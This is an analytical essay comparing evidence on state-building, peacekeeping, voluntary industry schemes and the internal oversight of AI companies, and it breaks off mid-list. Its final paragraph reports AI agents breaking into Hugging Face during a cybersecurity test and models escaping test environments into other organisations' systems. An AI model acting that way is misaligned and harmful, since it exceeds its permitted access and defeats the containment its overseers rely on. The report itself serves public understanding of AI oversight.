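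RAND's comparison of the UN with the United States also depends on which side each case is assigned to, which no statistical interval captures. The UN had peacekeepers in both Somalia and Bosnia before American-led forces took over, and RAND describes both UN missions as failures, but the study counts the two countries only on the American side. If they also counted as UN failures, the UN's record would be seven successes in ten cases. RAND concedes that a different selection of cases might have produced a different result, and that the American cases may have been harder.

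### A raw rate is not an effect

Suppose 25% of interventions lead to lasting democracy. Their effect depends on how many similar countries would have become lasting democracies without intervention. If that share is also 25%, the interventions make no difference on average. If it is 5%, they multiply the chance by five, and if it is 40%, they reduce it. The counts above can't show which case is true, because they include only countries where outsiders intervened.

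Payne thinks that even 14 successes overstate the case for intervention, since democracy was spreading around the world anyway. In Austria, the Soviet army brought the socialist Karl Renner to Vienna, and his provisional government declared a democratic republic in April 1945. The United States refused to recognise it for about six months. Payne concludes that Austrian democracy owed little to American nation-builders. Later events weakened another of his examples. He pointed out that Thailand had become democratic without the British occupation that neighbouring Malaysia had, but Thai generals seized power in 2006 and 2014.

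If interveners tend to pick poor and divided countries, a low success rate may reflect their poverty and divisions rather than the intervention. A better approach is to compare countries that had an intervention with similar ones that didn't. *Forced to Be Free?* (Monten and Downes, 2013) did this for 70 cases in the twentieth century in which one state removed another's leader by force or threat. It matched each target with countries that resembled it in the conditions thought to affect democracy.

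On average, the targets became little more democratic than their matches. The Belfer Center's *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*, a summary of their work, adds that democratic interveners did no better than authoritarian ones, and the United States did no better than other democracies. Interventions that only replaced the leader did worst. Building new institutions, for example by sponsoring elections, helped only if the country already had favourable conditions. Three of these mattered:

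- a developed economy;
- a population without deep ethnic or social divisions;
- earlier experience of representative government.

West Germany and Japan were both industrialised and fairly homogeneous, and both had some history of constitutional rule. France, Belgium and the Netherlands, where the Allies restored democracies after the German occupation, also count as successes. But they are weak evidence of whether outsiders can create a democracy where there was none.

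These results conflict with Dobbins's view that effort is the most important thing an intervener can control. He noted that, per head, Kosovo received 25 times as much money and 50 times as many troops as Afghanistan, and had done much better. With seven cases, though, effort is hard to separate from everything else that distinguished Kosovo, a small territory on the edge of the European Union. The evidence against his view isn't conclusive either. Peceny (2014) points out in *Article Review 26*, a review of the study, that active institution-building had a strong positive association with democracy in the full data. After matching, the association was weaker and significant only at the 10% level. Peceny also objects that the study covers only cases where an outsider removed the incumbent, which leaves out settlements such as the one that ended the Bosnian war. Institution-building might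 look more effective in a broader set of cases.

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and George Downs's *Intervention and Democracy* (2006) instead compared how each country's political institutions developed after an intervention with an estimate of how they would have developed without one. Interventions generally brought little improvement and often left countries less democratic than expected, whoever intervened. Their explanation is that an elected president who sends troops abroad wants policies that please voters at home, and a friendly dictator can deliver those more reliably than a government that has to win local elections. But as Peceny notes, Monten and Downes found that democracies often try to set up democratic institutions in the countries they invade, so unwillingness can't be the whole explanation.

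### Peacekeeping has a narrower aim and a better record

UN peacekeepers usually arrive after the fighting parties have signed an agreement, and their central task is to stop the war from restarting. In RAND's 2013 study, the parties consented to 17 of the 20 operations. All of those countries except the Democratic Republic of the Congo were at peace in 2012. None of the three operations without consent, in Somalia, Afghanistan and Iraq, had produced peace.

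This too is a raw rate, and parties that agree to peacekeepers may already have decided to stop fighting. RAND tried to measure how hard each case was with a statistical model of civil war, which gave an average risk of a new war within five years of under 10%. RAND thought this was much too low for countries that had only just stopped fighting, and guessed that in many of them the risk without peacekeepers was close to 100%. Peace in 16 of 20 countries would be unremarkable if the model were right, but if RAND's guess is closer, the missions prevented many wars.

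In *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008), the political scientist Virginia Page Fortna compared ceasefires in civil wars with and without peacekeepers. Peacekeepers tended to go where peace was hardest to keep, so a simple comparison made them look less useful than they were. After controlling for the difficulty of each situation, she found that they reduced the risk of another war by more than half.

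Later research supports her. *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace* (2021), by Barbara Walter, Lise Morjé Howard and Fortna, reviewed the quantitative studies and found that, despite different data and methods, they largely agreed that peacekeeping is associated with fewer deaths, fighting that spreads less and peace that lasts longer. Two of the reviewers have spent much of their careers on peacekeeping, but such agreement among independent teams is unusual for this subject. It is much stronger evidence than the pooled treaty studies provide outside trade and finance.

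Missions still fail fairly often by their own standards. In *Power in Peacekeeping* (2019), Howard counted 16 completed UN missions of the more ambitious kind since the Cold War and judged that 11 had carried out most of their mandates. The five failures include Rwanda, where peacekeepers were present during the 1994 genocide.

Keeping the peace also does not necessarily produce democracy. Six of RAND's eight UN-led cases were democratic in 2004, but when Fortna compared countries with and without peacekeepers in a separate study, she found no clear effect on democracy. She suggested that peacekeepers help democracy by providing stability, but may also hold it back by doing work that local politicians would otherwise have to do.

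### Loyal rulers and legitimate ones

David Lake's *The Statebuilder's Dilemma* (2016) offers a reason the more ambitious projects do so badly. State-building is expensive, so a foreign power usually takes it on only where it has interests at stake, such as a military base or an enemy next door, and it wants a leader who will protect them. But a new state lasts only if its people regard it as legitimate, which requires a leader who does what they want. Unless the people happen to want the same things as the foreign power, it has to choose between a loyal leader and a legitimate one, and Lake argues that it usually chooses the loyal one.

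On this account, the interveners with the strongest reasons to pay for state-building are also the most likely to undermine it. West Germany and Japan are exceptions, but they fit the theory because many people in both countries shared the American fear of the Soviet Union. Pei and Kasper's count also fits the theory. In seven of their 16 cases, the United States governed through a dependent local regime, and none of the seven was a democracy ten years after the Americans left. This doesn't prove that dependence caused the failures, since the United States may have used such regimes where democracy had little chance anyway.

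*Catastrophic Success* (Downes 2023) argues that an imposed leader can't please the foreign patron without angering people at home, and vice versa. It also finds that imposing a new regime makes civil war and the violent removal of the leader more likely. Interveners don't reliably gain the new regime's loyalty either. Downes and O'Rourke, in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, found that imposed regime change damages relations between the intervener and the target state more often than it improves them.

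Local elites can also undo the new institutions after the outsiders leave. Pei and colleagues found that the danger is greatest about four to six years after an intervention ends, around the second round of elections. The Dominican president Horacio Vásquez took office in 1924 as American troops were leaving. He later extended his term from four years to six, which gave the army an excuse for a coup, and three decades of dictatorship followed. In Haiti, supporters of Jean-Bertrand Aristide rigged legislative elections in April 1997, the year after a peaceful transfer of power. In Panama, by contrast, the new institutions survived the 1994 election, when the party of the former dictator Manuel Noriega won and was allowed to take office.

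### Institutions that only look right

Outsiders can build courts, ministries and police forces that have the right names and organisation charts but don't do their jobs. Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock call this isomorphic mimicry in *Building State Capability* (2017), a term from biology, where a harmless snake may have the markings of a poisonous one. Governments that depend on aid have to show donors that they are reforming. They do this by passing model laws, because that takes months and is easy to verify, while teaching officials to enforce the laws takes many years. Donors accept this because they also have to report progress. Uganda's anti-corruption laws, for example, scored 99 out of 100 in a rating by the campaign group Global Integrity, although bribery remained common.

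Weak institutions may then fail because they are given tasks they can't yet handle. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock recommend starting with a specific problem that local people care about, trying small solutions and keeping what works. Their method is plausible, but there is much less evidence that it works than that copying fails.

Elites sometimes have good reasons to keep an institution ineffective. RAND's 2013 study found the same obstacle in six very different countries: networks of patrons who hand out jobs and money in return for support. Outsiders could often persuade these networks to share power peacefully, but almost never to accept institutions that would limit how much they took. This helps explain why so many of the 20 countries gained peace without a much more effective government. Cambodia's government, for example, formally agreed to let the UN oversee its civil administration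 but refused to give up real authority, so the UN had little control in practice.

### Afghanistan and the one-year plan

Afghanistan looked like a partial success for a time. RAND's 2013 study counted it as a failure on peace, but over the first ten years of the intervention it had the largest gain in human development of any country with data and the third-largest gain in government effectiveness. More children were in school and fewer infants were dying. In August 2021 the Taliban took Kabul and the government collapsed, so Afghanistan now counts as a failure under nearly any definition of success that requires a lasting state.

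That same month, the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction, the American watchdog for the spending, published *What We Need to Learn*. The United States had spent about $145 billion on reconstruction by then. The inspector general described the work as closer to 20 one-year efforts than to one 20-year effort. Officials kept setting deadlines of a year or two for work that needed far longer, and then spent money quickly to meet them. Fast spending encouraged corruption and produced buildings and programmes that Afghans couldn't afford to maintain. Some American police advisers had prepared by watching television police dramas. Staff typically left within a year, so their replacements repeated old mistakes.

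Short horizons also distorted measurement. Programmes reported what they could count within a budget year, such as schools built or police officers trained, and those figures didn't show whether the police were effective. The watchdog's findings describe the waste persuasively, but it is harder to say how much of the collapse they explain. In 2022 the watchdog named the American decision to withdraw troops and contractors as the most important single cause of the Afghan army's collapse. Better planning might have built an army that could manage alone, or only delayed the collapse.

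### From failed states to a regulator in a working one

Many of the failures in this record stem from war, poverty or disputed sovereignty. A legislature that sets up a regulator in Canada or Germany doesn't have to end a war or settle who rules the country. The new regulator can use existing courts, police and tax systems, and if it fails, the rest of the state keeps working. The 25% success rate is therefore a poor estimate for a new regulator in a working state, whether for AI or anything else, and is probably too low.

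The closest comparisons are the countries where outsiders inherited a functioning administration. In Japan, the occupiers investigated about 2.5 million people with ties to the old regime and purged about 40,000, leaving most civil servants in place. Payne counts all four defeated countries on his list (Austria, Italy, Japan and West Germany) as successes, compared with 21% of his other cases. The Wilson interval for four successes in four cases runs from about 51% to 100%, too wide to be very useful. Payne would also say that these countries were likely to become democracies without much help.

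The causes of failure generalise better than the success rates, because several of them don't depend on war or poverty. Gujarat's old system of pollution audits, for example, had the right form but didn't work. A regulator funded annually has some of the same reasons to favour quick, countable results as officials had in Afghanistan. Lake's trade-off applies more loosely. A government can fill a new agency with loyalists, but other parties may then see it as partisan and close it when they take power.

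The lesson about consent in peacekeeping applies only partly to regulation. Peacekeeping does well where the armed parties have agreed to it, and a regulator presumably has an easier job too when its industry accepts the rules. But firms that reject a regulator resist through lawsuits and lobbying rather than violence, and the state can compel them to obey far more easily. An industry's consent may also be a sign that the rules require very little of it, as with the whaling quotas.

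The timing is also similar. The dangerous years for imposed democracies came four to six years after the outsiders left, and closures of American agencies peaked in the fifth year. The causes differ, and the match may be a coincidence. But the new democracies were most fragile when an election might bring the opposition to power, and changes of political control were dangerous for the agencies too.

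## How often industry self-regulation and voluntary programmes work

An industry that writes its own rules has consented to them from the start. In self-regulation, a firm or trade association sets and applies its own rules. In co-regulation, industry and government share the work, and a public body can step in. Researchers often study both as voluntary programmes, together with government-designed schemes that firms are free to ignore. Examples include codes on advertising to children, promises to cut pollution, and AI companies' pledges to governments.

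*Motivating Without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash, 2016) puts the number of voluntary environmental programmes at up to 200 in the United States and more than 300 in the European Union. Officials can often launch one without waiting for a legislature, and firms can choose the cheapest way to meet the goal. From 2010 the British government told its departments to regulate only after showing that alternatives such as voluntary codes wouldn't work.

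### A review of 161 schemes

McCarthy and Morling examined the evidence for that policy in *Using regulation as a last resort?* (2015), a report from the RSPB, a British bird conservation charity. No register of voluntary schemes existed, so they searched the web and kept the 161 schemes with enough published information to judge. More than half came from the EU, including Britain, and about two-thirds dealt with the environment. The researchers gave each scheme up to three scores.

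| | Low (0) | Medium (0.5) | High (1) | Schemes with a score | Low scores among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets met, or firms complying | up to 50% | 51–75% | over 75% | 91% | 64% |
| Ambition of the targets | no more than firms would do anyway, or too little for the policy goal | somewhat more, or close to the goal | much more, or enough for the goal | 30% | 78% |
| Uptake by relevant firms | up to 50% | 51–75% | over 75% | 52% | 57% |

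McCarthy and Morling calculated both the average and the product of the scores. In an average, a high score on one dimension makes up for a low score on another. For example, a scheme that every firm joins and obeys, but that asks for nothing new, has an average of (1 + 1 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.67 and a product of 1 × 1 × 0 = 0. The product is the better guide to impact, because such a scheme doesn't change what firms do.

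The product can understate a scheme's success, though, because anything up to 50% scores zero. In an example from the review, an industry adopts the government's target of a 20% cut in emissions, half the firms join, and 80% of those reach the target. If the firms are alike, emissions fall by 0.5 × 0.8 × 20% = 8%. The scheme has achieved 40% of the goal, but its product is zero because its uptake of 50% scores zero.

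Of the 161 schemes, 82% had a low score on at least one dimension and therefore a product of zero. Most of the other 18% had a score on only one dimension, so 18% is not a success rate. Of the roughly 26 schemes with scores on all three dimensions, only one avoided a low score, a success rate of about 4% (Wilson interval roughly 1% to 19%).

Companies can comply with a voluntary scheme that achieves little. The International Food and Beverage Alliance, a group of large food companies, promised to restrict its marketing of unhealthy products to children, and monitors it hired found that members kept more than 90% of their commitments. Children still saw almost as many advertisements for unhealthy food as before. Many food companies hadn't joined, and the pledges typically counted a programme as children's television only if under-12s made up a minimum share of its audience, set between 35%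 and 50%.

The RSPB campaigns for environmental laws, so it had an interest in the result, but it published every scheme's score so that others can check its judgements. A bigger limitation is that McCarthy and Morling didn't assess the quality of their sources, some of which were the industry's own reports. They also couldn't tell whether the vast majority of schemes had caused any change they saw. Their figures are therefore raw rates, like most counts of state-building.

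### What a threat of regulation adds

McCarthy and Morling also noted whether each scheme ran alongside regulations or taxes, or under a credible threat of regulation. They found that 39% of the schemes had such backing. Of these, 34% (about 21 of 63) had a medium or high score on every dimension assessed, compared with 8% of the rest (about 8 of 98). Schemes backed by an existing rule or tax scored about the same on average (0.41) as those backed by a threat (0.40).

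They call this result "indicative only", because the second group mixes schemes without any backing with schemes whose backing nobody had recorded. Governments may also make credible threats mainly where a problem is easy to regulate, and such problems may be easier for a voluntary scheme too. Even so, the gap is large, and there is a plausible reason for it. Coglianese and Nash describe economic models in which firms volunteer in order to avoid a law. In its simplest form, and assuming that the scheme would remove the threat, a firm joins if

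cost of the scheme < chance of a law without the scheme × cost of complying with the law

If a law would cost a firm $10 million and has a 30% chance of passing, the firm should be willing to spend up to $3 million on a voluntary scheme to prevent it. If the chance is 5%, it should spend no more than $500,000. Firms therefore tend to set weak targets when the threat of a law is weak. The threat may also fade once the scheme exists, which leaves the firm with less reason to keep its promises. Every firm would also prefer that its competitors pay to prevent the law.

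Strong incentives seem to help voluntary programmes mostly by persuading more firms to join. In the magazine Resources, Morgenstern and Pizer summarised seven case studies of voluntary programmes in the United States, Europe and Japan. None of the six that dealt with energy or climate cut emissions by more than about 10%, and 5% was more typical. Programmes with strong incentives did only slightly better per participant, but some enrolled nearly everyone. Britain's climate change agreements, which came with relief from an energy tax, covered almost all eligible sites and about 44% of the country's industrial emissions.

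A programme's total effect depends on how many firms take part and how much each one changes. The British sites produced 44% of industrial emissions, so if they had cut theirs by the typical 5%, industrial emissions would have fallen by about 2%.

German industry's climate declaration of 1995 had weaker incentives. Industry associations promised to cut fuel consumption by up to 20% from its 1987 level by 2005. They had met most of their commitments by 2000, which would count as success in an evaluation based on targets. But in cement, the only industry with enough historical data for a test, fuel efficiency had improved no faster under the declaration than over the previous two decades.

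### Participants compared with other firms

Comparing firms that join a programme with firms that don't is a better test than checking whether targets were met. Darnall and Sides (2008) pooled nine studies of American programmes, covering more than 30,000 firms. The trade magazine Environmental Protection reported that the study found non-participants did 7.7% better than participants, and 24% better than participants in programmes where firms monitored themselves.

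That is strong evidence that participation doesn't usually lead to a large improvement, but it doesn't prove that joining a programme makes a firm dirtier. The firms that most want the credit for joining may be those that find it hardest to reduce pollution, and they would compare badly with other firms even if the programme helped them a little.

Results can also depend on what researchers measure. In the early 1990s the EPA's 33/50 programme asked companies to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. Releases fell by more than both targets. But the EPA counted from 1988, before the programme began, and the Montreal Protocol already restricted two of the chemicals. Several studies credited the programme with part of the decline, but another that left out those two chemicals found that participation had increased emissions.

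A larger meta-analysis, *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* (Flankova, Tashman and colleagues, 2024), pooled 103 studies of 23 programmes and helps to explain why studies disagree. Whether participants' environmental performance improved depended on how rigorous a programme's internal rules and controls were. Rigorous rules and controls also helped participants' financial performance. A separate meta-analysis, *Voluntary Regulation of the Environment* (Li, 2021), also traced the conflicting results to differences in programme design.

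*Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) groups the controls a programme can use into outside audits, public disclosure and sanctions. Some direct evidence supports audits. Companies need an independent certifier's approval to claim ISO 14001, an international standard for managing environmental impact. *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, a study of thousands of American factories, found that the standard attracted companies with better records, which then improved further. The size of the gains varied a lot with the comparison group and the measure, but an outside check seems to affect both who joins and what members do. As with the pollution auditors in Gujarat, much presumably depends on who chooses and pays the certifier.

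Certification doesn't always help. *The Evidence Base for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of “Sustainable” Certification* found 37 studies of labels for sustainably produced goods and services. Only 14 used methods likely to give credible results, and only six of those 14 found any environmental or social benefit.

Potoski and Prakash point out that strict rules make a programme's label more believable but put firms off joining. A hypothetical strict programme that cuts emissions by 15% at a tenth of an industry's plants would achieve the same 1.5% total cut as a lax one that cuts them by 2% at three-quarters of the plants. Some programmes offer several levels to ease the problem, such as the green-building standard LEED, which runs from Certified to Platinum.

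### Free-riding in the chemical industry

Free-riding means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to pay for it. In an invented example, an industry of 100 equal firms has a bad reputation. Cleaning up costs a firm $1 million and improves the industry's reputation by an amount worth $3 million, which all 100 firms share. The firm gets back only $30,000, so it has no reason to act alone. If all 100 cleaned up, each would spend $1 million and gain $3 million. A company with 40% of the industry would clean up alone, because its share of the benefit would be $1.2 million.

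American chemical companies had a shared reputation of this kind in the 1980s. Polls showed that most people didn't distinguish one company from another. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's main trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt.

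King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste but didn't say by how much, so a company could technically comply by using less office paper. Each company graded its own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

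King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked by comparing members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They used the emissions that 3,606 plants reported to the EPA and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They treated a plant as dirty if it emitted more than they predicted from its size and line of business. Members were dirtier than other companies when the programme began, and afterwards they improved more slowly.

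The difference in speed was statistically significant in the simpler models, but not once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies. They are therefore more confident that the programme failed to speed up its members than that it slowed them down. Emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, and without non-members for comparison, people could easily have credited Responsible Care with the fall.

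King and Lenox blame two forms of opportunism, adverse selection (firms with poor records join to hide among better ones) and moral hazard (members make less effort because nobody checks). Their evidence for adverse selection is weaker than it first appears. The companies that took part in 1990 belonged to a trade association more than a century old, so most probably hadn't joined because of the programme, and companies that entered later didn't differ much from existing members. Moral hazard fits the slow improvement better. Members would also have looked dirtier at the start if they reported their emissions more carefully than other firms did.

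Later research was more mixed. In 2013 Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that plants owned by Responsible Care members polluted more than comparable plants owned by non-members, but they found in a companion study that the programme had reduced accidents. Both results make sense if companies acted on whatever most threatened their shared reputation, since another Bhopal would have hurt them far more than slow progress in cutting routine emissions. King and Lenox had warned that a trade association can protect its members by changing how the public sees a problem without fixing it.

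After the criticism, the association replaced the codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification, its representative told the Duke Chronicle in 2002. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a government report according to which his research with Lenox directly helped improve Responsible Care.

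### INPO and the nuclear operators

Supporters of self-regulation often cite the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American electricity companies founded it in 1979, about two decades after commercial reactors began running in the United States and months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees described the change in nuclear safety that followed as a surprising success for self-regulation.

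Experts from INPO and from other operators inspect every American reactor about every two years. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that about 13,000 people have taken part in these reviews. INPO also holds an annual conference where company heads see a ranking of the best and worst performers in a closed session, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*.

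INPO has no legal authority over the operators, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO. That authority belongs to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects plants and can fine their owners. But INPO can report its findings to the NRC. King and Lenox write that it had done so twice, and that the NRC ordered a plant to shut down in one of those cases.

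| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks members | each company grades itself | experts from INPO and other operators |
| Sanctions | expulsion, never used | peer pressure, with the NRC able to fine or close a plant |
| Size | 130 to 160 companies in King and Lenox's data | 27 members in a recent count |
| Competition between members | ordinary | limited, because most were regional utilities |
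| What members share | a reputation | a reputation, accident liability and exposure to the same regulator |

It is hard to say how much the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) improved safety. Reactors had far fewer unplanned shutdowns by the 1990s than in 1980, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its own rules over the same years, and operators gained experience. Every company with a working reactor joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. INPO also keeps its plant ratings confidential, which probably makes its reviews more candid but prevents outsiders from checking them.

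The reviews can also miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through part of the reactor's steel lid, damage that neither INPO nor the NRC had caught.

If INPO did work, one explanation is that the operators shared the cost of each other's accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act, when damages exceed a plant's own insurance, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute. Devanney, a critic of the NRC, argues in a Substack post that this shared liability led the operators to create INPO, and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

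The dates only partly fit this explanation. In 1979 an operator's maximum contribution was $5 million per reactor for each accident, which was small for a company that owned a nuclear plant. Congress didn't raise it to $63 million until 1988, when INPO was already well established. Operators had more to fear from the government's response to an accident. Within weeks of Three Mile Island, other companies had to shut down reactors of similar design for modifications.

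Companies can still free-ride when an accident at one would hurt them all. A nuclear operator that skimps on maintenance keeps all the savings but bears only part of the loss if an accident damages the whole industry. Chemical companies were in a similar position after Bhopal, and members of their Responsible Care programme still improved no faster than other companies. But the shared risk does give companies a reason to inspect one another honestly. Unlike the auditors whom plants hired in Gujarat, a nuclear engineer who overlooks a fault at another company's plant may put their own employer at risk.

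Evidence from outside the nuclear industry supports peer inspection. The studies of ISO 14001 and of self-monitored programmes both suggest that members behave better when someone else checks them. INPO's inspectors also know how to run a reactor, which makes it harder to hide problems from them.

The NRC's effect is harder to isolate because INPO has never operated without it. The 161 schemes suggest that a regulator in the background helps, and Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", but a regulator's presence alone may not be enough. The EPA regulated chemical plants throughout the 1990s, but nobody could use its powers to enforce the Responsible Care codes, whereas INPO's findings could lead directly to action by the NRC. This link between the private inspectors and the public regulator probably mattered more than shared liability, though one successful case isn't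 enough to be sure.

Other industries may also lack the conditions that made INPO possible. In a set of slides, James Ellis, who once ran INPO, lists several that were unrelated to its design. A single accident had transformed the nuclear power industry, and its companies competed little, used essentially the same technology, and had few trade secrets to protect from visiting inspectors.

Offshore oil drilling was an early test of whether the model would transfer. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, the presidential commission investigating the spill invited INPO officials to one of its meetings. Its co-chairman said it might recommend a similar body for oil companies, in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010). The commission did recommend one, and warned that the American Petroleum Institute should not run it because the institute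 lobbied for the industry. In 2011 the oil companies nonetheless set up the Center for Offshore Safety within the institute.

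## How firms govern themselves from within, and how they differ from states

The oil companies kept control of their new safety centre by putting it inside their own lobby group. A single firm that sets up a check on itself has even more control, because it writes the rules, picks the first members and pays for it. Nobody has shown that 70% of organisational change efforts fail, although that is the figure people quote most often about whether firms can change from within.

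### The 70% claim

The claim began as a guess in *Reengineering the Corporation* (1993), in which the management writers Michael Hammer and James Champy urged companies to redesign their work from scratch. Their "unscientific estimate" was that as many as 50% to 70% of the companies that tried this didn't get the dramatic results they wanted. Within a year or two, academic articles were citing the guess as a finding and giving only the 70% figure, according to Lean Blog's *Do 90% of Lean Transformations Really Fail?* (2026). Bain's *The users guide to reengineering* attributes the 70% figure to Hammer. Hammer objected in 1995 that reengineering has "no inherent success or failure rate".

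Other writers extended the claim to all kinds of change. In 2000, Michael Beer and Nitin Nohria of Harvard Business School called it a "brutal fact" that about 70% of all change initiatives fail, but gave no source. *Do 70 per cent of all organizational change initiatives really fail?* (Hughes, 2011) examined five published versions of the claim and found "no valid and reliable empirical evidence" for it. *Success and failure in organizational change* (Burnes and Jackson, 2011), published earlier that year in the same journal, had asserted that there was "substantial evidence" for the 70% figure. In *Reflections*, Hughes (2022) complains that the editors of a later special issue cited his own paper in support of the idea that change tends to fail, and that the journal refused to correct it.

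The true failure rate could still be high. In *Strategy implementation*, Cândido and Santos (2015) collected estimates of how often business strategies fail, which ranged from 7% to 90%. They give a range of 28% to 90% for strategies in general, as opposed to specific kinds such as mergers, but they overlook a British survey in their own table with figures of 8% and 22%.

Much of the spread in failure rates comes from how failure is defined. One researcher followed 14 companies that installed advanced manufacturing technology. The technology worked in all of them, but only 14% became more competitive, so the failure rate is 0% by the first measure and 86% by the second. In an IBM survey, 59% of projects missed at least one of their goals for time, budget and quality, while only 15% missed all of them or were stopped by management.

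Other figures come from misreadings. Two writers estimated that bad execution causes 70% of strategy failures, but a widely cited book reported that 70% of all strategies fail. If, for example, 30% of strategies fail, bad execution would cause 0.7 × 30% = 21% of all strategies to fail, less than a third of the quoted figure.

Cândido and Santos also note that most of the highest estimates come from consulting firms, which can use them to sell help with change. Jones, Firth and Ogunseyin found that most of 200 case studies of organisational change described successes, but that sample may be biased towards success if companies are more willing to let researchers write about changes that went well.

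The 70% figure is therefore unusable, and no other single number can replace it. Even a sound figure would fit this question poorly, because in most of these studies managers were trying to change how their company worked, whereas an oversight body has to restrain the managers themselves.

### Four internal checks

Whether a firm's internal oversight body can restrain managers depends on who appoints its members, what they can block, what information they can see, and who can abolish the body. Weakness on one of these points can cancel strength on the others. For example, a board with a veto achieves little if managers decide which problems it hears about.

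| | Google's AI ethics council (2019) | Meta's Oversight Board | OpenAI's non-profit board | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it | Google | Meta chose the first co-chairs, who helped choose the rest | the directors fill their own vacancies | Anthropic chose the first trustees, who choose their successors |
| What it can block | nothing | Meta's decisions on individual posts and accounts | in law, almost anything | nothing directly, but it elects company directors |
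| What it may see | what Google chose to share | case information that Meta supplies | company records | advance notice of some major decisions |
| Who can end it | Google | Meta, by not renewing its funding | the directors, subject to state attorneys general | a large enough majority of shareholders |

Google announced its council of eight outsiders in March 2019 and planned four meetings that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her statements on transgender people and immigrants. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before it met. The council got through the adoption stage but never reached establishment. It could only advise, so closing it removed no constraint on Google.

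Meta's Oversight Board has lasted much longer. Its members hear appeals about posts that Facebook and Instagram have removed or left up, and they published their first decisions in January 2021. Meta has promised to carry out their rulings on individual cases unless doing so would break the law. Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust, so it can't take the money back after a decision it dislikes, though it can decline to add more.

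The Oversight Board's rulings bind Meta but cover very little of what it does. In 2022 users sent the Board about 1.3 million appeals, and it published roughly a dozen decisions. Its wider influence depends on policy recommendations, which Meta must respond to but need not accept. The Board reported that it had made 191 recommendations by April 2023, and that Meta had fully or partly implemented, or reported progress on, about two-thirds of them. By late 2025 the Board had made more than 300 and put the share at about three-quarters, again including partial measures. Neither figure shows how many of the changes Meta would have made anyway.

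Meta has also ignored the Board on important matters. In 2023 the Board ordered Meta to remove a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents, and recommended suspending his accounts. Meta removed the video but left the accounts open. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech, and the Board later criticised it for acting hastily. A high rate of compliance with the Board's rulings therefore doesn't show that the Board has much influence over Meta's biggest decisions.

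OpenAI's non-profit board had far more formal power. From 2019 it controlled the company that sold OpenAI's products, and its directors owed their duty to the non-profit's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Many of them stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

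OpenAI's directors had every formal power they needed, but they couldn't run the company without its staff, and they had told the staff very little about their reasons. A better-prepared board might have kept enough support to prevail, so the episode doesn't prove that such boards always lose.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended its charity's control of the company. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it announced in May 2025 that the charity would keep control. The charity probably kept it because the attorneys general could have gone to court. Under the structure completed that October, the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of the company and gained the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. A safety committee of the foundation's board can halt the release of a model. At first, nearly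 all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so most of them were overseeing themselves.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The company designed it so that the trustees would elect a growing share of its directors, and eventually a majority. The trustees can't stop a model's release and would have to rely on the directors they chose. A large enough majority of shareholders can also rewrite the arrangement without the trustees' consent. No public conflict between the trust and Anthropic's management has tested any of this, and OpenAI's directors also looked secure until they fired their chief executive.

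### Safety policies and the pauses of 2026

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also write safety policies that tie precautions to what a model can do. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pausing training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The version that took effect in February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

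A reasonable argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may let less careful ones get ahead. But a pledge that lapses when rivals are close gives little protection just when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. OpenAI had made a similar allowance in April 2025, when it reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

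Both companies nonetheless held back some work in 2026. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed that its models had also escaped from test environments and entered other organisations' systems, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* recounts. The companies then announced a series of restrictions:

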